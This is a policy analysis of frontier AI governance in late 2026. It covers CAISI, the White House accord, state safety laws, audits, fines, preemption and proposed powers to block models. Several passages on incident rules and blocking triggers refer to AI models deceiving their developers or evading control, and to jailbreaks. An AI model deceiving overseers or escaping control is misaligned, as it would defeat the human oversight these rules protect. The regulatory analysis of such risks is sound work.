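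CAISI became weaker during the year. According to a November Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or soften unwelcome findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. By the time of the report, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

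The centre's budget works out at $2 million for each of the five companies. That is enough to pay experts to question a model, but hardly enough for regular trials that test whether people can use it in a laboratory. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which makes commercial sense because a favourable result is worth more to a company if people trust the tester.

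Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing, so a future Commerce Secretary could presumably shut it down. A developer can also presumably refuse to renew its agreement. Either decision could end CAISI's biological testing of that developer's models.

### What has happened under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models for biological and chemical threats and for hacking during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside evaluator are to check that the controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

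An outside audit improves on the pledges of 2023 and 2024, but the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The accord also does not require anyone to publish the results.

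The administration followed up slowly at first. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. In November the administration had still not explained how it would oversee compliance with the accord, as Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* noted.

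The first deadlines came from a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" for their board committees to have met to review compliance.

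Oddly, the auditors start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against are due. A board committee meeting early in January might also have nothing definite to compare the company's conduct with. The dates are still useful, because anyone can now check whether a company has named an auditor on time. It will be much harder to learn what the auditor finds unless the companies choose to disclose it.

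The accord also covers only part of the industry. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or any Chinese developer.

### What makes a voluntary measure hold

A company that cares only about money keeps a voluntary measure as long as

c < b + d × L

where c is what the measure costs, b is the business it brings in, d is the chance that people find out if the company drops it, and L is what the company loses if they do. Suppose a programme of biological testing costs $50 million a year and attracts $10 million in business, and exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost contracts. The programme survives if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If a rival stops testing and releases its models sooner, delays might raise the cost of the programme to $130 million. The chance of exposure would then have to be above 60%. One company's decision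 to stop can thus lead others to stop too.

Publication makes it more likely that a lapse will be detected. If a company has to report every quarter how many people took part in its biological tests, someone will notice when the number falls to zero. The same drop would not contradict a general statement that the company "takes biosecurity seriously".

Buyers can raise both b and L. A government can refuse to buy models that developers have not let outsiders test, and TechTarget expects that taking part in the review under Executive Order 14409 may become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. But a large customer can also press developers to weaken their safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Procurement conditions are therefore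 safer when set by published rules than when left to one department's discretion.

Insurers can offer lower premiums to companies that take precautions, as they did when they helped spread multi-factor authentication. The discounts are probably too small to fund precautions against biological risks. For example, if a company pays $20 million a year for cover and an outside audit earns it a 25% discount, it saves $5 million, which may pay for the audit but not for a $50 million testing programme. Many insurers are also excluding AI from their policies.

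Courts can give a voluntary standard some force. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that commitments like the accord can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. If six leading developers hire outside auditors and a seventh does not, someone harmed by the seventh company's model could cite that as evidence of carelessness. Such evidence helps only if the victim can show that the model contributed to the harm and the company can pay, and both are doubtful after a mass-casualty attack.

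The prospect of regulation may matter more than any of these. A company that expects a strict law if the industry misbehaves has a reason to behave and to complain about rivals that do not. Anthropic named an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons for rewriting its policy, which is some evidence that promises weaken when a law seems less likely. The accord leaves open the possibility of regulation, since its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, so companies have little reason to expect this soon, at least at the federal level.

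### Sharing information without breaking competition law

When a company bans a dangerous user, other developers need to know quickly, because the user may open an account with one of them the same day. Companies already exchange some warnings, and the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2026 that it would extend its information sharing beyond its members. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so cautious lawyers may advise against detailed exchanges even when the purpose is safety.

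The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. A company can describe a new jailbreak to a rival without restricting anyone's business, but agreeing to delay a class of models for six months does restrict business and looks like an agreement among competitors to limit supply. The president's signature on an accord does not change the statute. Baker Botts notes that the head of the FTC, which enforces competition law, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep rivals out. The companies could not safely assume that he would approve of a joint pause.

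Cybersecurity offers a model for legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust and other claims when they shared technical signs of an attack under its rules. Executive Order 14409 also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and essential services share the software faults that AI models find. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported its launch in July. Neither was designed for a biologist who takes his questions from one chatbot to another, because those questions don't exploit a software fault.

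A similar protection for sharing information about biological and chemical misuse should cover jailbreaks, evidence about banned accounts and the results of dangerous-capability tests. It should exclude prices, release dates and ordinary customer data, because sharing these would help companies collude. If one company wrongly bans a virologist and four others copy the ban, she loses access to every leading model. To guard against this, companies should share the evidence for a ban along with the user's name, decide for themselves whether to act on it, and tell banned users how to appeal.

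Congress could also let an official approve a joint pause for a limited time. A legal duty to pause would be simpler, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

### When a promise should become a duty

Many voluntary measures should stay voluntary even if companies carry them out badly. For example, if a developer lets its quality certificate lapse, its customers can respond. A broken commitment becomes a reason to legislate when it was meant to protect people outside the company and its customers who have no way to respond.

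One sign that voluntary commitments are failing is that a company abandons a promise when it becomes expensive and says it cannot act alone. Anthropic's change to its pause pledge fits this pattern. More persuasion is then unlikely to help, since the company may already agree that the measure is right.

It is also a bad sign when outsiders still cannot tell, after several years, whether companies are keeping a promise. In 2023, developers promised to protect unreleased model weights, but two years later 11 of the 16 scored zero for what they had disclosed about doing so. The law should at least require developers to show an independent evaluator how they protect these weights.

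Full participation matters more for some voluntary measures than for others. A company that stays out of a bug bounty scheme mostly puts its own customers at risk. But if a frontier developer refuses biological testing, an attacker can choose its model over equally capable ones that have been tested. One such refusal is enough to justify a legal duty to undergo testing, however well the other developers behave.

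Repeated failures of the same kind should also count, especially when a company has already promised to fix the cause. So should missed deadlines, if they were clear, and the accord's deadlines offer an early test. If a signatory has no auditor by the end of 2026 or no minimum standards by the end of January 2027, Congress will have good reason to require those steps by law. If all six signatories meet the deadlines but publish nothing about the results, Congress will have almost as good a reason to require disclosure.

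## Legal duties to disclose, audit and report

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if a developer breaks its framework or lies about it. The EU takes a similar approach but specifies in more detail what the framework must contain.

### Making a framework binding

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these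 risks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a trial with 300 people before each major release, then releases a model after a trial with only 100. Under SB 53, this breaks the law, and California's Attorney General can sue. Without SB 53, the company might lose some trust for breaking its promise, but it would not have violated this law.

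But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. A competitor that promises only a short multiple-choice test complies by running it, even though that test gives much weaker evidence about uplift. Promising more creates more legal risk, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop the 300-person trial on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the new framework and justification on 1 July.

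ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls the state laws necessary steps that do not guarantee adequate frameworks. The laws are still useful because a company that weakens its promises must do so publicly and explain why, and anyone can compare its framework with its rivals'. A binding framework, even a weak one, is also better evidence of what a company does than a strong voluntary one.

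### The duties side by side

The New York and Illinois laws use California's basic design. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make detailed rules. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code of Practice, shows what the duties involve. Under the template, a developer reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It also gives independent evaluators access to versions with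 minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. METR warns that the template may not comply fully with the Code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
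| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Depends on severity |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, in the Code |
| Outside review | Optional, but the company must disclose its use | Optional, but the company must disclose its use | Annual compliance audit | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

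Illinois also delays some of its disclosure rules. Its transparency report requirement, like its audit requirement, starts in January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

It is too early to judge the three state laws by their enforcement, because only California's is in force as of December 2026. California's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may not show which company had a problem.

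### What companies have to report

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this narrowing among legislators' changes to the bill.

Requiring an injury before a theft must be reported defeats much of the purpose of reporting. The authorities most need to know about a stolen model before anyone has used it to hurt people, when they can still look for the thief and warn other companies. The federal FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control.

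Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be enough for an event like the Hugging Face break-in to count. In California, such an event, with no deaths or injuries, would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the company could argue that the exception for tests designed to elicit deception applied.

Neither law clearly requires a company to report a user it catches trying to make a weapon, because misuse must be reported only once it has caused harm. Anthropic could probably have kept its five cases of suspicious biological research to itself. A duty to report serious attempts confidentially would help investigators connect a person's activity across several companies. The duty should require strong evidence, though, or companies would protect themselves by reporting thousands of ordinary biologists.

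The deadlines matter most when a company doesn't yet know how dangerous an incident is. All three states require a report within 24 hours if the company discovers an imminent risk to life. Otherwise, California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). An outbreak that doubled every three days would double once in 72 hours but grow 32-fold in 15 days. An early report will contain mistakes, but the company can amend it later.

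### Whistleblowers

The employee responsible for running a test knows if the company skipped it, which an official can't tell from reading the company's framework. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against safety staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made the report every month on the investigation.

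The rule on evidence makes this protection fairly strong. Once an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. That is a much higher standard than showing that another explanation is likely.

However, these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. This is a serious omission, because companies often hire outside biologists for red teaming, who may be the first to see a dangerous answer. Anthropic proposes that federal law protect contractors too.

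The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but Illinois protects employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting among the Illinois law's distinctive features.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The earlier bill required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

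SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed duties on companies that provide computing power. The shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial parts, and CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include it. Leaving it out weakens protection against catastrophic misuse less than it might seem, because a company can already shut down a model it hosts, and a legal duty would not enable it to shut down a stolen copy on someone else's computer.

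The removal of audits and the reduction in fines matter more. California legislators added outside review to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York also dropped compulsory outside review, and Morrison Foerster reports that the state's 2026 amendments cut its two maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

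CSIS concludes that bills succeed when they stay close to what companies already do. Illinois is a partial exception, since its audit requirement passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Opposition to audits may therefore be weaker than their removal in California and New York suggested.

### A compliance audit and a judgment of risk

A company can pass a compliance audit, which checks whether it did what it promised, and still have inadequate safeguards. An independent risk assessment examines whether those promises, and everything else the company does, are enough to keep the public safe.

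A company that promises only a multiple-choice test will pass a compliance audit if it ran the test and followed its own rule for the score. An evaluator judging the risk would ask whether the test can detect uplift at all, and could conclude that the company has no good evidence that its model is safe. Conversely, a company that promised 300 participants but recruited 290 has broken its framework, though the missing ten probably make no difference to anyone's safety.

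Illinois requires only a compliance audit. The auditor assesses the company's "substantial compliance" and its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor will therefore catch a company that breaks its commitments, but won't judge whether those commitments are strong enough.

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials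 saw it. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have to report that within seven days.

The bill also lets the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California's law does not. If it did so, even a compliance audit would test a company against requirements the company did not write itself.

The evaluator's standard can let developers omit safeguards that are well worth their cost. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $10 billion. The model would pass even if another safeguard, costing $200 million, would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion in expected harm. A better standard would also require any precaution that costs much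 less than the expected harm it would prevent.

The evaluator can recommend corrections, and the company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. But the bill itself imposes no fine for rejecting the recommendations, as long as the company responds on time and doesn't misrepresent what it has done. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Without such regulations, an unfavourable report might lead only to bad publicity, unless the danger were imminent enough for the government to suspend the model.

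### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Developers that choose their own evaluators can look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators are qualified, and each has an independent 30% chance of approving a developer's poor safeguards. If the developer can find out how all five would decide before hiring one, the chance that at least one will approve is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% if the evaluator is assigned at random.

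Under the usual conflict-of-interest rules, an auditor can still lose next year's contract by being strict this year. Illinois prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for compliance audits.

Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund could pay them. ARI favours moving towards two evaluators for each type of risk, one that the developer chooses and one that the government assigns. Two evaluators cost more, but a large disagreement between them would be a sign to the government that something is wrong. A levy on all large developers could pay for both.

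Evaluators also need enough access to find out what a company has left out of its report, such as an alarming test result. The FRONTIER Act would let them see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. Anthropic's narrower proposal would give them a company's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions, but no general right to inspect records.

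The FRONTIER Act lets developers protect secrets by requiring compliance auditors to work on the premises and forbidding them to make copies. An evaluator judging the risk must disclose any material limit on access, so readers can see when secrecy has weakened the assessment. Officials can challenge excessive redactions in the published report. Anthropic would generally let evaluators publish their concerns about the developer, as long as they protect confidential details.

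The hardest problem may be finding enough qualified people. ARI says there is no healthy market for independent verifiers yet, and Anthropic also calls the field immature. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop. That may be enough for compliance audits, since accountants and security firms already do similar work. Judging a biological trial or a new jailbreak takes rarer expertise, and many people who have it work for the companies or recently did.

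Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to obtain an evaluator's judgment of risk would begin one year after the government licensed the first evaluator able to take on a client. If no evaluator qualified, the duty would never begin. To attract evaluators, the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. This protection may bring more firms into the market, but it also leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

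ARI proposes that government examiners do all the work at first and always judge adequacy themselves. This avoids waiting for a market of private evaluators to develop, but CAISI's budget of $10 million a year could not pay for continuous examination of every leading developer. Government examiners may also face political pressure to approve a favoured company or obstruct an unpopular one. It seems better for the government to assign private evaluators and keep a smaller public team that can repeat their tests, provided both publish their conclusions.

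### How large should the fines be?

For a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, a single $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. A fine of $1 million a day would take about 0.6% of revenue for as long as the violation lasted.

Suppose the developer saves $50 million by skipping tests that it promised in its framework and that the law requires. The violation lasts 100 days, and a court counts it as a single violation.

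| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Maximum in this example |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million per violation per day | $100 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.95 billion |

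If regulators detect half of such violations, a fine must exceed $100 million to remove the financial gain. The state fines are far too small. A court might count each model or missing document as a separate violation, but it would need more than 100 violations in California to exceed $100 million. In New York or Illinois it would need at least 35, even if every violation after the first drew the higher $3 million fine. Fines under the FRONTIER Act only just reach $100 million after 100 days, while EU fines could exceed that amount many times over.

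A flat fine also takes a much larger share of revenue from smaller companies. Over a year, a fine of $1 million a day would be about 61% of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million, but about 0.6% for one that earns $65 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue would take $18 million from the smaller company and $1.95 billion from the larger one. Anthropic, which would itself face larger fines under such a rule, proposes that penalties rise with worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, but doesn't suggest a percentage.

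The laboratory in the earlier example has $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending, so 3% of revenue would be only $6 million, whereas 3% of spending would be $60 million. The maximum should therefore be based on revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger.

Court orders may influence a rich company more than fines do. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, so a company could not simply pay a fine for each day of delay and carry on. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that fail to.

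### One national rule or a national minimum?

Companies have good reasons to want one set of rules. A developer might have to report the same incident to three states, each with its own form and deadline. If ten more states passed laws with slightly different definitions, lawyers would spend much of their time reconciling them without making any model safer.

So far the problem is fairly small because the three state laws are so similar. States can also remove some of the duplication more simply. California can accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. Other states could do the same without giving up the power to set stricter rules.

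The FRONTIER Act as introduced would go much further than removing duplication, because it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws and their rules on child protection and state purchasing. State attorneys general could sue for federal penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

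The wording would leave two gaps. The bill sets no delay for preemption, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework under federal law. State duties could therefore disappear months before federal ones replaced them. The preemption clause on incident reports is also broader than the federal duty, because it refers to any "AI model". A state might be unable to require a small developer to report the theft of a specialised biology model, even though federal law would not require the report. Congress could close both gaps by preempting a state duty only when an equivalent federal duty already applies to the same developer.

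Supporters of state action also point out that states can try a rule before the whole country adopts it. Congress can copy Illinois's audits if they work, and other states can avoid them if they turn into an expensive formality. A complete federal ban on state regulation would end such experiments. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them.

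ARI proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. A company that met the federal standard would also satisfy any equal or weaker state requirements. Anthropic would accept some preemption of state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal.

The FRONTIER Act may now be moving closer to ARI's position. In November 2026 Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to displace only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him.

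Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the rewrite's chances. But their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill, so losing Obernolte's support could matter a great deal.

The rewrite would also need a way to decide which law is stricter. A state might require developers to report every theft of weights within 15 days, while a federal law required reports within 72 hours but only for thefts that injured someone. Neither law would be stricter in every respect, so if courts had to compare each law as a whole, companies could spend years arguing over which one applied. Congress should have courts compare each part of a duty separately. In this example, a developer would then have to report every theft within 72 hours.

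## Mandatory testing before release and the power to block it

California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but their frontier AI laws include no procedure for keeping a dangerous model off the market. During 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups proposed many such procedures. The proposals differ mainly in what happens after a model does badly on a test.

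### From compulsory tests to licensing

Under the weakest option, a developer must submit its model for testing and disclose the result, but still decides whether to release it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is close to this. It would ban the release of the most powerful models until their developers took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, but a bad result would not by itself block a release. The senators had earlier proposed a licensing system, and two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, supported a similar one.

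Testers can also recommend changes. OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release and suggest safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. That would pressure companies somewhat, since few executives would want to explain after an attack why they had ignored a written warning about pathogens. But a company that thought the testers were wrong, or feared losing its lead, could release the model anyway.

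A stronger law lets a court or an agency suspend a model. The public bears the risk of a model staying in use while the government tries to persuade a judge, but if an official can act first, the company loses sales even when it turns out to be right. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce.

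Licensing is the strictest option, because a model stays off the market until the government approves it. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, comes close to licensing. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

| Law or proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Time limits | Court review | Status in December 2026 |
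|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release of a highly capable model | The developer, after CAISI's recommendations | To be set by statute; release allowed if CAISI misses the deadline | No order to challenge | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluator reports within 72 hours of finishing its assessment | Built in, because a judge decides | Circulated to lawmakers in October |
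| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | After a final order; constitutional claims at any time | In the House; revision under way |
| EU AI Act | Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate | European Commission | None fixed | EU courts | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
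| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA reviews and recommends, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; release allowed if the government misses the deadline | Presumably the ordinary rules for agency decisions | In two House committees |

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to add safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and it doesn't have to show that harm is imminent. But the power covers only the European market, so someone elsewhere could still use the withdrawn model to make a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

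Several other American proposals are stronger than the FRONTIER Act but less settled. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government testers inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block models that looked unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of these and the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive.

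On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published its own draft, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and ban the most dangerous ones. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, still in committee, goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a review process, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

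None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain while the two parties share power.

### A worrying result under the FRONTIER Act

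Suppose the original FRONTIER Act is in force and one of the largest developers is selling a new model. On 1 March, the developer's outside evaluator concludes that the model gives trained biologists substantial help with a dangerous virus and that the developer's safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

If the evaluator judges the risk to be imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so by 4 March. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives then lets the Secretary issue a provisional order without waiting for a technical assessment. The company normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip this step if there is no time for it, but must explain why in writing.

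If the Secretary serves the order on 5 March, it takes effect at once. It need not cover the whole model, and could block only virology questions from unvetted users. The order must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it.

The company has until 15 March to ask for a hearing. The government must show the company the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 14 April at the latest.

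The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 19 April, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, based on a written finding. A final order issued on 18 April would last 90 days, until 17 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

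Before a final order, the company can sue only on constitutional grounds. Afterwards it can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C. to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Either side can then appeal.

Fixing the problem would probably be faster. If the company closes the hole in its safeguards on 20 March and applies that day to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer by 3 April, and must lift the order if the company has met the order's conditions.

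A developer that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is less than 6% of daily revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion a year, so executives may worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, which is up to ten years in prison. By default, the order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't distil the suspended model into a new product and sell that.

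All of this depends on the evaluator calling the risk imminent. If it reports only that the safeguards are inadequate, it can recommend corrections but does not have to refer the case for an emergency order. The Secretary can also suspend models from smaller frontier developers, but those developers don't need such an evaluator, so someone else has to notice the danger.

### The same result under two other bills

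Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, but the department would then have to convince a judge. Judges can issue emergency orders within a day when a case is clear, but a dispute between biologists about how much a model helps could take weeks, and the model could stay on sale throughout. Like Anthropic's June framework, the draft leaves out chemical weapons, so it would not apply if the model helped with a nerve agent.

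Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed stronger measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called on 30 November for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for the government to have the power to block models deemed unsafe.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would ideally discover the problem before anyone could buy the model. The developer would have to hand over the model with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. If a worrying result came on day 28, the NSA could use the 30-day extension and recommend stronger safeguards without having to show that an attack was imminent. But the company could release the model on day 61 even if the government had not finished its review.

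The bill ties reviews to a model's first release and later substantial modifications. That does not help much if someone finds a jailbreak a month after release and the model has not changed. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover that case, but the Act requires no government review before release. A good law would need both government review before release and emergency orders.

### The suspension of June 2026

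In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its frontier models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though it had no power to require testing before release or to block a release. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long.

The episode shows that officials can act quickly without a new law, which is useful when Congress has not passed one. They also didn't have to prove an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

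Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign buyers and governments. They are poorly suited to stopping an American who buys a subscription in the United States and wants to make a pathogen. If a company could reliably limit a dangerous model to domestic customers, officials might have no grounds to apply export controls.

Export controls also give a company less protection than an order under the FRONTIER Act would. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control statute, exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review. A FRONTIER Act order would come with an expiry date, a hearing and a report to Congress within three days, none of which is a normal part of an export control directive. Other developers could also learn what to avoid from the published final order.

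A published finding matters even more when the government and the company are already in conflict. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension. The ban gives people a reason to ask whether the suspension was a punishment, though it does not show that it was, and a written finding would help them judge.

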